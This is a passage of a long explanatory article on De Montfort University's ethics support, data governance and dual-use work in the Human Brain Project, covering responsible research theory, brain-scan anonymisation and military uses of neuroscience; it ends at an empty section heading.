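# De Montfort University's ethics and responsible innovation work in the Human Brain Project

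## The Human Brain Project, De Montfort's role and its theory of research ethics

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a European research project that combined neuroscience and computing. It ran from October 2013 to September 2023, and the European Commission paid for most of it under its "flagship" scheme for future and emerging technologies. A division of philosophers, social scientists and specialists in public consultation and research ethics worked alongside the neuroscientists and engineers. Bernd Stahl and his colleagues at De Montfort University's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility (CCSR), in Leicester, ran the part of that division that handled daily ethics work, which included permissions, data protection and advice to scientists. They also wrote a theory of this work, which explains much about the procedures they built.

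### From brain simulation to infrastructure

Salles, Bjaalie and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Brain Project*, describe the project's aim as an integrated understanding of the brain, from molecules and genes to networks that span whole regions. The human brain has some 86 billion nerve cells, each with about 10,000 connections, and no single laboratory can collect the data needed to understand it. The HBP therefore set out to give scientists shared data, models and computing power. Its work covered neuroscience, medicine and computing, including brain-inspired robots and computer chips.

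The early plans put more weight on simulation. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who initiated the project, wanted to use biological data to build a model of the brain from the bottom up. In July 2014 several hundred scientists signed an open letter of protest to the European Commission. Some critics doubted that anyone could simulate a human brain within ten years, others feared that the project would take money from the rest of neuroscience, and many disliked that the same people set the scientific direction and managed the organisation. After a mediation and a first official review, the HBP changed its governance and made research infrastructure its main product, keeping simulation as one method among several. The infrastructure, EBRAINS, continued after the project ended.

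Figures for the Human Brain Project's funding vary. *Beyond Research Ethics* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2019) puts the core funding at more than €400 million, and *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2021) puts it at about €450 million. A results booklet from the project gives a total of €607 million, which includes the partner institutions' contributions. In 2019 the project had 116 partners in 19 countries, each with its own rules on research ethics.

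### The Ethics and Society subproject

*Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (Bitsch, 2023) collects essays by people who worked on ethics in the HBP. In the preface, the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and the philosopher Kathinka Evers, who first led that work, trace it to a 2011 planning meeting in Paris. Changeux chaired the meeting, so the wish for an ethics programme did not come only from the humanities. The programme became the last of the HBP's twelve subprojects and was therefore also called SP12.

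Its share of the budget is uncertain. In 2019, Stahl's team put it at approximately 3%, and Salles and colleagues at about 4.5%. Evers and Lise Bitsch put it at about 5% in the Human Brain Project's closing brochure (2023). None of them explains the calculation. On core funding of €400–450 million, these shares would be about €12 million to €22 million over ten years for the whole subproject, not just De Montfort.

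Four institutions led the four work packages. The division of labour followed AREA (anticipate, reflect, engage and act), a British framework.

| Work package | AREA activity | Lead institution | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Anticipate | King's College London | Nikolas Rose |
| Neuroethics and philosophy | Reflect | Uppsala University | Kathinka Evers |
| Public engagement | Engage | Danish Board of Technology Foundation | Lars Klüver |
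| Ethics Support | Act | De Montfort University | Bernd Stahl |

De Montfort's work package originated in a call, after the HBP's first phase, for "ethics management" to correct shortcomings in compliance, meaning how the project met legal and ethical requirements and showed that it had met them. According to Stahl and colleagues, the team soon found that it could not simply impose rules from above on such a varied project, so it turned to discussion with the scientists, and Ethics Management became Ethics Support. Stahl and colleagues add that the change followed no master plan and grew out of many conversations with researchers, project officers and outsiders. The theory is therefore best read as practitioners' account of what they had found workable, rather than a scheme they designed from first principles and then tested.

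### Who did what at De Montfort

Stahl led the work package and was also HBP Ethics Director, an office that *RRI in the HBP* (Stahl, 2021) lists as part of the project's governance. Will Knight ran compliance, which his De Montfort University staff profile, *Dr William Knight*, describes as making sure that all HBP research had the right regulatory approval. Tyr Fothergill led data governance. Simisola Akintoye, a lawyer, reviewed legal questions and data protection and later became the project's Data Protection Officer. Inga Ulnicane led the work on researcher awareness, which De Montfort shared with the foresight group in London. Outside Leicester, Manuel Guerrero, who had posts at Uppsala and at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, led an important part of Ethics Support, the network of Ethics Rapporteurs who were the contact people in each scientific division.

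In April 2020 the HBP dissolved its subprojects. Bitsch, of the Danish Board of Technology, led a new work package for responsible research, with Arleen Salles of Uppsala as her deputy. Stahl led two of the work package's tasks. Compliance and data governance moved into the part of the project building the infrastructure.

Stahl moved to the University of Nottingham in October 2022, a year before the HBP ended. According to his University of Nottingham staff page, *Bernd Stahl*, he directed CCSR from July 2010 to September 2022 and remained a member of the centre into 2023. He also stayed with the HBP. *Realising Ethics and Responsible Innovation in a Large Neuroinformatics Project* (Stahl, 2022), a talk of 17 October, still lists him as Ethics Director, and Bitsch and Salles use the same title for him in March 2023.

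The Leicester team continued its own tasks. The programme for the February 2023 closing conference, the Danish Board of Technology's *The Future of Responsible Brain Research*, lists Akintoye as Data Protection Officer and gives her De Montfort post. For the anthology a month later, Damian Eke wrote on data governance, Knight on compliance, George Ogoh on training, Ulnicane on military and other worrying uses of research, and Achim Rosemann on artificial intelligence. All five gave De Montfort as their affiliation.

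### Two versions of responsible research

The official framework for this work was responsible research and innovation (RRI). Stahl's team uses the definition in the Rome Declaration, a 2014 European policy statement, which describes RRI as the continuing process of "aligning research and innovation to the values, needs and expectations of society". Research funders had a practical reason to like the idea, because they had learned from public opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified organisms that people who pay for research may refuse its results.

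Two versions of RRI were in use. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adapted one, AREA, from work by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. Researchers who follow it try to foresee what their work might lead to, examine their own purposes and assumptions, discuss both with people outside the laboratory, and change the research in response. The European Commission preferred the other, which has six "keys": gender equality, ethics, science education, open access, public engagement and governance.

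AREA consists of activities that people can apply to any question that comes up, whereas the keys are policy areas that an official can check one by one. A laboratory could have a balanced staff, open publications and a valid ethics approval without anyone asking who might misuse its results, a question that AREA raises at the start. The HBP organised its ethics division around AREA and spread responsibility for the keys across the project. Other parts of the project were responsible for most of the work on open data, central management handled science education, and gender equality moved into the RRI team only in the last phase.

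AREA has a gap too, because it prescribes procedures without specifying which issues they should address. In his essay for the anthology that Bitsch edited, Stahl recalls a long early argument over whether to draw up a list of expected issues, which the team called the "laundry list". Opponents argued that possible future issues are endless and that a list would spread the team's effort too thin, and they won. The Commission's reviewers kept asking what the issues were. In 2023, Stahl wrote that he would now argue more strongly for the list, because ethical issues change slowly and past ones are a fair guide to future ones.

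### What ethics review boards miss

Most biomedical scientists know ethics as an application to a committee, called an institutional review board in the United States and a research ethics committee in many European countries. Before a study starts, its leader describes the ethical issues and how the team will handle them. The committee approves the plan, rejects it or asks for changes, and the leader must return to the committee if an unforeseen issue arises. The system owes much to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, and to the American Belmont Report of the 1970s. Stahl and colleagues grant that it works for familiar problems. The rules are fairly clear, and researchers know what they have to do.

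They object to what the application leaves out. A committee judges in advance, from what its members happen to know, and that knowledge can change afterwards. For example, scientists long thought it enough to remove names and facial features from a brain scan before sharing it, but researchers have since shown that they can identify a person even from a scan without a face. Stahl, Ogoh and Walter point out in *Rethinking ethics and compliance in interdisciplinary and big data-driven neuroscience projects* that such a scan then legally counts as personal data again. A committee that had approved the sharing in good faith could not have foreseen this.

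A committee also focuses on protecting the individual participant. That is right for a drug trial, but it draws attention away from effects on people who never took part, such as workers whose jobs a new technology changes. Even consent means less in research on very large datasets, because few people can understand what will happen to their data, and its uses may change later.

Review boards examine how scientists carry out a study but assume that its goal is worth pursuing. That assumption often holds in medicine, where the goal is usually to understand and treat disease, but it is much weaker in computing. If an ethics process never covers products and outcomes, reviewers will not notice when the assumption is wrong.

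Finally, the arrangement separates ethics from science. Researchers fill in a form, specialists assess it, and both may then consider the matter closed. Stahl's team considers this the worst fault because it closes questions that ethics should keep open and leaves no room for shared responsibility.

The team also repeats a complaint by the bioethicist Robert Klitzman and others that review is slow and costly, may not protect anybody, and uses money that could go to research. This complaint fits poorly with the team's other criticism, that boards are too narrow. The natural remedy for slow and costly review is less of it, but the De Montfort proposal addresses narrowness by adding a broader kind of ethics work, which the team concedes costs more. The case against the boards also rests on published criticism, some of it about the social sciences, and *Beyond Research Ethics* does not describe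 an HBP study that caused harm after a board approved it.

### Handing the judgement to those affected

As an alternative, the team turned to discourse ethics, which the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed from Kant's ethics. Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want as laws for everybody. Discourse ethics keeps this test but requires the people an action may affect to carry it out together. In Habermas's version, a norm is valid only if everyone affected agrees to it, or could agree, as a participant in open discussion.

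When Stahl and colleagues apply this to research, they open to debate several questions that a review board treats as settled: whether experts can name the ethical issues beforehand, whether the project's aim is acceptable to everyone with a stake in it, and who should deal with a problem.

In the HBP, the debate took place in many overlapping conversations. Ethics Support sent a questionnaire to the leader of every research task, then followed up with queries and comments until both sides understood the work the same way. It also talked with the Ethics Rapporteurs, the Commission's reviewers and the Ethics Advisory Board, a group of independent outside experts. Patients and ordinary citizens took part mainly through the public engagement group, which was run by a partner. The HBP's three large engagement efforts reached more than 3,300 people, according to Stahl and colleagues in 2021.

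This falls some way short of agreement among all those affected. Most of the regular speakers were professionals paid by the project or the Commission, and the public spoke at events and through intermediaries. Habermas's condition served as an ideal to work towards, but it could hardly have served as a test of whether a given HBP policy was valid. The philosophical link between discourse ethics and RRI is also less developed than it looks. Stahl's team calls discourse ethics a key root of RRI but says it lacks the space to argue the point in detail.

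### Who is responsible when everyone is

When responsibility is shared, each person can assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Rainey, Stahl and colleagues (2019) address this well-known weakness in *Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project*. Their answer to who is responsible for ethics in the HBP is "You are!", meaning that scientists are responsible for the ethics of their own research just as they are for its results. They draw on Apel, who wanted an idea of responsibility for collective action that neither reduces to individual blame nor lets individuals pass the burden to institutions.

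But if everybody is responsible, someone has to make sure that the responsibilities fit together. Stahl calls this meta-responsibility. Researchers already have a duty to collect and analyse data properly, universities to account for their spending, and funders to choose projects by suitable criteria. Meta-responsibility is the duty to maintain, coordinate and align such duties, and to shape new ones where none exist, so that the research as a whole serves acceptable ends. In the HBP, Ethics Support took on this duty.

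Animal experiments show how responsibility is divided. The scientist in charge remains answerable to the local ethics authority under the law of the country where the laboratory is. Ethics Support asks the scientist for the approval, stores it in a central registry and follows up if it is missing. It is responsible for making sure the project as a whole knows whether scientists are meeting their obligations.

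For less routine questions, Rainey and colleagues make everyone who takes part responsible for the quality of the discussion. Participants must help to bring in the right people and see that good questions get a proper hearing. If the discussion fails, all who contributed to it must put it right. The theory is vague about what happens if a scientist still refuses to change course. It specifies who coordinates, but gives nobody the power to stop a study. Stahl and colleagues list enforcement and sanctions among their unsolved problems. The HBP could leave this open because national ethics authorities could refuse permission and the Commission audited the project's ethics, in some periods two or three times a year.

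### The objections, and how far the replies go

The authors raise most of the objections themselves, and the plainest is cost. A standing team that talks to scientists for ten years is far more expensive than a form completed before the start. Rainey and colleagues call their own work "extremely labour-intensive", but they think flexibility requires this labour and hope that routine will reduce it. The 2019 article also acknowledges that the expense can breed resentment, since researchers who think that all knowledge is good see the money as lost to science. It responds that research in tune with society keeps public trust, and with it the permission to continue. That is a reasonable argument for spending something on ethics, but it does not show that this approach earns more trust than a cheaper one. The authors say that they have no baseline for comparison, since nobody can know how the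 HBP would have developed under a different regime.

Unequal power is a deeper difficulty. Discourse ethics refers to an "ideal speech situation", in which everyone can speak, change their mind and work towards agreement. HBP discussions brought together junior and senior academics, administrators, Commission officials and reviewers, some of whom had influence over the others' money or careers. Stahl and colleagues draw on Habermas to reply that nobody claims the ideal exists, but people must be able to imagine it to organise a real discussion at all. This defends the concept but does not help a junior researcher who disagrees with a professor, and they accept that imbalances of power significantly impaired the HBP's own discussions.

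The funder's power also shaped the agenda. Reviewing eight years of work, Stahl and colleagues found that compliance tends to dominate RRI in practice, because it is much easier to explain why a legal duty is urgent than why a broad question about the future is. They also report that members of the ethics team disagreed about what RRI meant and who could speak for the group. Regular dialogue can itself become bureaucratic, which would bring back the complaints about boards that prompted the theory.

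The team has least to say about the objection that its approach is open to capture. If a wider public helps set the goals of science, well-organised groups with little knowledge may come to steer it, for instance by mobilising religious or ideological opposition to a method. By contrast, a board of scientific peers seldom questions whether the research should exist. In the 2019 article, the team concedes that the worry is valid and that a deliberative approach must take it into account, but goes no further. The concession is awkward because one of the team's main criticisms of scientific peers was that they were reluctant to question the purpose of research.

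Even so, the article ends by calling dialogue "the only way forward", which is more than its argument supports. Throughout the project, the conversations supplemented conventional review and relied on its authority. In their later piece with the psychiatrist Henrik Walter, Stahl and colleagues make a more moderate claim. They write that existing ethics committees will still be needed and will probably extend their remit, while scientists make philosophical questions part of their research.

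## How the ethics checks and data governance worked, as reported by those who ran them

### From questionnaire to registry

The conversations with scientists started from a questionnaire that Ethics Support sent to every task leader. It followed the self-assessment for Horizon 2020, the European Commission's research programme at the time. According to Rainey and colleagues, the issues ranged from animal experiments and data protection to whether a machine could be conscious. Ethics Support sorted the answers, then assigned and followed up an action wherever a task raised an issue.

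Scientists, collaborators, Commission reviewers and members of the public could also suggest issues. The Ethics Manager proposed these to the subproject's steering committee for inclusion in the Ethics Map, which plotted how likely each issue was to arise against how large its social impact would be. The map helped the team decide where to spend its limited time. Closely regulated work tended to score low on likelihood, because researchers already knew how to handle it, while unregulated work tended to score high on both axes. The team based these judgements on exercises inside the project and on wider research.

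The team wrote standard operating procedures for recurring issues. If no procedure fitted, it drafted an Ethical Issue Action Plan, which defined the problem, named the tasks it affected, listed open questions and next steps, and set a review date. Ethics Support then went through the draft with the scientists and managers concerned until they agreed on it.

The permissions went into the Ethics Registry, an encrypted online store. An overview file listed each task, its leader, institution and country, the type of issue and the status of the permission. Commission reviewers could also consult it.

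Ethics Support checked that scientists had ethical approval documents and that these covered the work they planned to do, so an approval for one experiment could not be used for another. The approvals came from the authorities and committees where the research took place. Ethics Support could not grant them, and Fothergill, Knight and colleagues (2019) state in *Responsible Data Governance of Neuroscience Big Data* that it was not an ethics committee.

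### Rapporteurs, advisers and the public

Ethics Support also interviewed the leaders of all the subprojects and surveyed project members online. Stahl and colleagues report that ideas of ethics differed between disciplines and that the scientists needed more continuous contact. The project therefore appointed the Ethics Rapporteurs, as its outside advisers had suggested.

Each Rapporteur kept and regularly updated a "one-pager", a short document on the ethical and social issues in their division's research. Together the one-pagers gave an overview of the whole project. Because most Rapporteurs were researchers, they could notice changes in the science that an outside ethicist might not hear about until much later. The arrangement was vulnerable to staff turnover because Rapporteurs who changed jobs took their contacts with them.

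The Ethics Advisory Board paired its members with the Rapporteurs, so each division had a regular link to an independent expert. The board advised the HBP's Science and Infrastructure Board and could take up an issue on its own initiative. Its membership changed with the research and later included specialists in the ethics of robotics and information systems.

Anyone outside the project could raise a concern through a public website, the Point of Registration of Ethical Issues (PoRE). Rainey and colleagues valued it because people could describe a problem in their own terms rather than the scientists'. They say it received submissions but give no numbers, so it is hard to know how much the public used it.

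### Data governance from collection to deletion

Data protection became urgent as the HBP prepared to open its online platforms in March 2016. The Ethics Manager prompted the creation of a working group, which produced terms and conditions for the Collaboratory, the project's shared online workspace. In 2017 the Ethics and Society subproject published an Opinion on data protection and privacy, with an action plan.

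The HBP then appointed a Data Protection Officer, who examined how research teams handled personal data and advised them. It also set up the Data Governance Working Group, in which representatives from across the project wrote common policy. Both arrangements lasted, and both had more to do once the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018.

Fothergill and colleagues call the resulting approach "responsible data governance". Ordinary data governance keeps data usable, accurate and secure within the law. Their version adds the four AREA activities at each stage of a dataset's life.

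| Stage | Anticipate | Reflect | Engage | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Social effects; how little data would suffice | Is the research needed? | Participants and communities | Write guidelines |
| Processing | Will the data work with other systems later? | Why process them this way? | People who register and analyse data | Update handling rules |
| Curation | Security failures, decay, changed consent | How long to keep the data, and why | Users and administrators | Keep storage secure; report breaches |
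| Sharing | Effects on participants and users | Users' motives; credit for the data | Users and community groups | Control and adjust access |
| Application | Effects of the results | Readings that ignore the original context | Subject experts | Publish negative results; monitor outcomes |
| Deletion | Consequences of removing or keeping data | Remaining copies and backups | Users and administrators | Set retention schedules |

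The scheme adds the most in its later rows, which contain questions that no review board can settle in advance, such as who will ask for the data in five years or how many copies will exist by then. However, Fothergill and colleagues offer the entries as examples and do not report how often HBP scientists worked through them.

### A hospital dataset on its way to the platform

The clearest example is the Medical Informatics Platform, which shares medical data with researchers worldwide. Fothergill and colleagues describe the standard route for such data, not the history of one dataset.

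If a hospital team wants to contribute data from its patients, the local ethics committee must first approve the study. Before the research joins the HBP, the team sends Ethics Support the approval, the participant information sheets and consent forms, and an account of how it protects sensitive data. A specialist in research on humans reviews the consent documents, and the Data Protection Officer reviews the handling of personal data.

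Some questions have no standard answer. A scan may reveal an unexpected tumour, and the team needs to know whether to tell the patient. Other patients may be too ill to consent, and someone has to decide who can consent for them. Ethics Support discusses these questions with the researchers and the division's Rapporteurs, and avoids blanket rules because circumstances differ between hospitals. Once the questions are settled, Ethics Support records the result in the Registry.

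After collecting the data, the hospital team must fully anonymise them before they can go on the platform. When the data are uploaded, the Data Curation Team, part of the project's neuroinformatics division, does a second check by comparing the hospital's documents with the entry in the Registry. If the two do not match, the curators, the hospital and Ethics Support try to find out why.

Having two groups look at the documents at different times is sensible, because a study can change between its approval and its results. Both checks are still largely of documents, so they could reveal a missing consent form or an approval for the wrong study, but not whether a patient had understood the form. Fothergill and colleagues do not say how many datasets failed either check, or what happened if discussion did not resolve a mismatch.

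### Foreign data, lost records and faces

The system was based on the assumption that approvals from different EU countries were equivalent, but this did not extend to data from outside the EU. A non-EU country's ethical rules may be defensible and still fall short of European requirements, and Ethics Support had no general way to establish equivalence. Refusing all such data would have excluded a great deal of valuable brain data from the United States and Asia.

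Old datasets caused a different problem, because a collection might lose the records of where it came from and what participants had agreed to as it passed from a research institute to a hospital and then to a university. Some public datasets are so widely used that scientists assume someone has already checked them. Fothergill and colleagues describe these difficulties and also ask how far the HBP is responsible for what other researchers do with data from its platforms, but they leave the questions open.

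Brain scans cast doubt on the requirement of full anonymisation. The Leicester team knew that researchers could sometimes identify a person from a scan even with the face removed. *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* (Eke, Aasebø and colleagues, 2021) examined how serious the problem was. The GDPR applies to pseudonymised data, which someone can still link to a person using additional information, but not to anonymous data.

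Laboratories can disguise a scan by cutting away everything except the brain, or by removing the face, blurring it, or replacing it with an average one. In one experiment that Eke and colleagues cite, face-recognition software still identified 28% to 38% of participants after researchers had removed the faces from their scans with popular tools. For comparison, *DefaceQA* (2026), a paper on software for checking such tools, cites a success rate of 83% in matching three-dimensional renderings of head scans to photographs. The brain also has individual features. Without any facial data, another group identified people from statistical patterns of brain activity with 95% accuracy.

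These figures do not mean that a stranger can put a name to any scan. Eke and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can see another person's brain in the street as they can a face, so an attacker relying on brain features needs a second scan already linked to a name. But such links may become easier to find as databases grow. Eke and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a brain scan is anonymous, and that almost all processing of individual data now achieves pseudonymisation at most.

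This is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of the Medical Informatics Platform, in which hospitals must fully anonymise their data. Knight and Stahl co-wrote both articles. If the second is right, a hospital could hardly meet that requirement by removing faces from individual scans before sharing them. Methods that do anonymise, such as combining data from many people or adding random changes, destroy much of what scientists want to study. Even removing the face can spoil an analysis, because researchers who locate the source of electrical signals in the brain need to know the shape of the head.

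Eke and colleagues therefore recommend treating scans as personal data and controlling who may use them. They want participants to be told clearly that researchers may share their scans, institutions to assess the risks before sharing, and users to identify themselves and sign an agreement. In their comparison of databases, EBRAINS was among those that required a user agreement. At the other extreme, Brain-Development.org supplied a spreadsheet with participants' dates of birth. The comparison did not cover how well each database had obtained consent.

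EU law has become less settled since then. Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) explains that the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not always personal data. The European Commission proposed writing a version of this into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), which oversee data protection at European level, urged legislators to reject the new definition, arguing that it would narrow protection and misstate the Court's position. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, decided to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

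The Court's ruling may help brain researchers less than others. A laboratory that receives coded survey answers without the key may have no realistic way to identify the respondents. A brain scan itself contains identifying features, so withholding the key offers less protection.

Sharing data internationally adds further complications, because data that count as "de-identified" under American health privacy law would generally still be personal data under the GDPR, according to Eke and colleagues. *The status of MRI databases across the world* reports that the International Brain Initiative, a partnership of national and regional brain projects, has produced a position paper with considerations for each stage from collection to deletion. But Ochang, Eke and Stahl (2023), in *Towards an understanding of global brain data governance*, found that the world still had no common framework for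 governing brain data. They reanalysed interviews with 21 neuroscientists, seven of them from North America and three from Africa. The neuroscientists justified their views on data in different ways, some by duties and others by consequences or personal virtues. The sample is too small to represent whole regions, but it suggests that an international agreement would have to bridge differences in moral reasoning as well as in law.

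### The team's own assessment

After eight years, Stahl and colleagues gave a mixed verdict on their work. They found that compliance tended to push out wider questions, and the GDPR is an example. This new law, with its clear obligations, got the attention of scientists and managers, and the project found resources for a Data Protection Officer. They accept that obeying the law is part of responsible research, but they worry that people will think it is all that responsible research requires.

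The Opinions caused more open conflict. The ethics team published three, on data protection, dual use and artificial intelligence, after consulting people inside and outside the project. Some scientists questioned whether the team had a mandate to make recommendations to the project, and whether such documents should be public. Both sides had grounds for their position, because scientists had to work under recommendations they had not chosen, while an ethics team that needed their permission to publish would have lost some of its independence.

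The governing bodies later found a way to share the work. They set up a project-wide working group to follow up the dual-use Opinion and proposed a broader collaboration between disciplines on the issues in the Opinion on artificial intelligence. Stahl and colleagues note that scientists took the initiative in both cases. This is some of the better evidence that the Opinions had an effect, because the scientists could have ignored them.

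Elsewhere, success was hard to prove. The team could count published papers, workshops and the approvals it had reviewed, but it could not tell from these numbers whether scientists thought differently or designed better studies. Recommendations from public events were hard to trace once they had passed through several working groups. Some scientists also saw excessive bureaucracy as an ethical problem in itself, and complained that RRI barely addressed it.

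Rainey and colleagues had earlier given a more optimistic account, writing that frustration with ethics as a box-ticking exercise had "overwhelmingly" given way to a fairly positive attitude, though they cite no survey for this. In 2021, Stahl and colleagues reported that some scientists were eager to discuss social questions, while others saw them as a distraction.

### How much insiders can show

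Nearly everything known about these procedures comes from people who designed or operated them. The 2019 article on data governance is based on internal documents, legislation and its authors' own observation of meetings. The authors were all working for the HBP, and they concede that this could lead to "a degree of self-censorship", including unconsciously withholding facts that might embarrass the project.

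Case studies of this kind are good evidence of how the system was meant to work and who took part in it. Outsiders would have struggled to reconstruct the two checks on hospital data, for example. The authors had little to gain from reporting that scientists had challenged their mandate, so their admissions also deserve some weight.

Their claims of success need more caution. Fothergill and colleagues write that their approach achieved results that a purely bureaucratic system would probably not have produced, but they had no baseline against which to test this. Even simple figures would have helped, such as how many tasks lacked a permission at the first check, how many uploads failed the second, and how often a conversation with Ethics Support led a scientist to change a study. The Registry seems a likely source for the first figure, but the articles give none of them.

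### What was to remain

RRI in the HBP relied on temporary funding, while EBRAINS was meant to last. To continue the work in EBRAINS, Stahl and colleagues proposed "responsibility by design", which meant building responsibility into the infrastructure's organisation, technology and user community so that it would not depend on a separate team of ethicists. They also wanted this approach to influence decisions about which large research projects to start. They observed that RRI usually begins after the main decisions have been made and can then make only marginal changes.

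EBRAINS was an example of the problem, because the HBP had made infrastructure its main product years before the team proposed the concept, and the decision to build it was largely settled by then. The team also acknowledged that they could not yet assess the approach, because its effects would appear only after their funding had ended, when there might be nobody left to measure them.

*Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy* (Stahl and Bitsch, 2023) describes one practical product of this work, an online toolkit covering four topics: public engagement, data governance, neuroethics, and equality, diversity and inclusion. For each topic, users watch a short video about a researcher with a dilemma and take a quiz with no wrong answers. The data governance video is about how researchers can balance protecting participants against the need for discovery. The toolkit also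 links to training material and academic articles. Its designers left the term RRI out of the title because they expected few neuroscientists to recognise it.

Inga Ulnicane, Tara Mahfoud and Arleen Salles, who all worked on ethics in the HBP, object that toolkits and checklists narrow RRI. A tool's designers have to decide beforehand which questions matter, whereas according to the team's own theory, people should discover them in discussion. The quiz partly answers the objection because it encourages users to compare options instead of looking for the correct one. But the choice of topics does not answer it, since dual use and artificial intelligence, the subjects of two of the three Opinions, have no sections of their own. Some partners withdrew from the toolkit because they found its common format too narrow and general, which suggests that the problem also arose in practice.

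Stahl and Bitsch also warn against expecting large numbers of people to use the toolkit. Attendance at the HBP's related training courses, most of them online, was typically less than half the number of applicants. They suggest that researchers may have been tired of video meetings after the pandemic. Making the toolkit compulsory would raise its use but might drive scientists away from EBRAINS.

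The change in funding made all this harder. Member states pay for most of EBRAINS through national groups of institutions, which decide what services to offer, and the EU put little emphasis on ethics in its call for transitional funding. Stahl and colleagues had expected legal duties such as data protection to survive more easily than foresight or public engagement. In March 2023, six months before the HBP ended, a vision for ethics and society in EBRAINS had been published, and a committee was planned to take responsibility for it. EBRAINS had not agreed to put the toolkit on its website, where it preferred to list technical services, and nobody had confirmed the money or staff to keep the toolkit up to date.

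## Military and other worrying uses of brain research: consultations, workshops and a working group

### A definition borrowed from export control

Horizon 2020, the EU programme that paid for most of the HBP, barred military research by requiring projects to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". In the US, as Ulnicane (2020) explains in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU*, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the military, helped to fund the BRAIN Initiative. DARPA explicitly aimed to develop neurotechnology for military use.

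The European Commission's guidance allowed military organisations to take part in a project. It also allowed scientists to develop general-purpose technology that an army might want, provided the research had a clear civil focus. By the mid-1990s, the Commission recognised that half the projects in its research programmes had a strong dual-use dimension, meaning the same work could serve civilian and military purposes.

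Applicants had to report dual-use issues on an ethics checklist, and its guidance took the definition of dual use from EU export control law. This covered items "normally used for civilian purposes" that might have military applications or help to spread weapons of mass destruction. The definition suits customs inspections, but a neuroscientist who studies how nerve cells store a memory has no item to export and little idea who will use the findings in twenty years. According to Ulnicane, the definition leads many scientists in basic research to think that dual use doesn't concern them. It also recognises only civilian and military uses, so it could miss police use of the same findings to interrogate suspects.

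The definition did fit some of the HBP's work. Guerrero (2023), in *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP*, names two risks at the project's supercomputing centres that export law covers directly: someone might re-export controlled components, or pass on confidential knowledge about them. The Commission's checklist covered other kinds of harm in a separate question about results that people could misuse for unethical purposes. But applicants answered it in the grant proposal, before they had any results, and the De Montfort team criticised ethics review in general for this timing.

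### Four domains instead of two

The ethics team began work on a broader approach in 2015. Much of the thinking came from the Foresight Lab at King's College London, where Tara Mahfoud, Christine Aicardi, Saheli Datta and Nikolas Rose wrote *The Limits of Dual Use* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2018). They argued that funders who forbid military research are regulating intentions, which cannot stop others from later using well-meant research for hostile purposes. The line between civilian and military had also blurred, since governments use soldiers for security at home and universities take money from both civilian and military sources. Mahfoud and her colleagues therefore wanted regulators to look for specific harmful uses in four domains.

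| Domain | Research | Possible worrying use |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Weak electrical stimulation of the brain, which reduced bias against outsiders in a 2015 experiment | Shaping attitudes to minorities; managing protests |
| Security | "Calmatives", chemicals that incapacitate people by acting on the nervous system | Riot control, with a risk of deaths |
| Intelligence | A helmet that tracks brain activity by shining infrared light through the skull | Lie detection and involuntary brain scans |
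| Military | Brain implants that let injured people move artificial limbs | One soldier controlling several distant robots |

Some of these dangers were more immediate than others. Russian forces had already used a calmative to end a theatre siege in 2002, and many hostages died of fentanyl overdoses. Lie detection from brain scans was much less certain, because the evidence came from volunteers whom researchers had told to lie, and a frightened suspect's brain may behave differently. Mahfoud and colleagues acknowledge this, and also accept that some political uses, such as better anti-smoking campaigns, may raise few ethical concerns. The domains show where to look for harm, but each use still needs its own assessment.

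The implants best illustrate why the older distinction fails. DARPA invested heavily in them for wounded soldiers, and the same technology can help paralysed civilians, so the source of funding is a poor guide to whether a use is good. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about research in general, citing contact-tracing tools that served public health during the COVID-19 pandemic but raised fears of long-term surveillance.

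Not everyone accepted the whole scheme. The magazine printed replies, also under the title *Limits of Dual Use*. One correspondent welcomed more precision about political, security and intelligence uses but had reservations about the military domain. An ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania wanted military neuroscience to be as open as possible, because much of the fear of misuse comes from not knowing what armed forces have developed or hope to develop.

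### The Opinion on "Responsible Dual Use"

The ethics team's Opinion, published on 21 December 2018, covers neuroscience and brain-inspired computing for political, security, intelligence or military use. Such work counts as dual use of concern if it could threaten "the peace, health, safety, security and well-being of citizens", or if people carry it out without responsible regard to that possibility. Under the second condition, careless work is of concern even when nobody can yet point to a harmful product.

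The examples include attempts to "enhance" soldiers, the manipulation of emotions, ways to incapacitate opponents, software that analyses images or detects threats, and armed robots that use machine learning to find targets. Several of these come from computing, the HBP's other main field.

The definition is broad enough to include a police force or a political party, but it gives no threshold. Supporters of a face-recognition system would say it protects citizens' security, opponents would say it threatens their well-being, and both could cite the Opinion. The Opinion acknowledges that people will go on debating which research is of concern. It makes institutions and research cultures responsible for that debate, rather than leaving it to each scientist's conscience.

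For the HBP, they recommended that the project:

- assess its research for dual use of concern
- make sure that people use its data and services responsibly
- consider on what conditions it should work with institutions that receive military funding
- teach its scientists about the subject.

The group asked the EU to look beyond researchers' intentions, fund studies of the problem, and set up an advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with political, security, intelligence or military potential. Research Professional News reported that the group had also raised the concern that open science makes it hard to manage the uses of brain research responsibly.

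De Montfort was one of several contributors to the Opinion, whose 18 authors include Stahl, Fothergill and Ulnicane. Ulnicane joined the work only in December 2017, about two years after it began. The Foresight Lab supplied much of the concept, and the Danish Board of Technology ran the public consultation. Another author, James Giordano of Georgetown University, led an HBP task on dual use and also served on DARPA's advisory panel for neuroethics, according to his biography in Giordano and DiEuliis (2021). His career gave the group some first-hand knowledge of military research. It also illustrates the Opinion's observation that civilian and military science are hard to separate.

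### From experts to citizens

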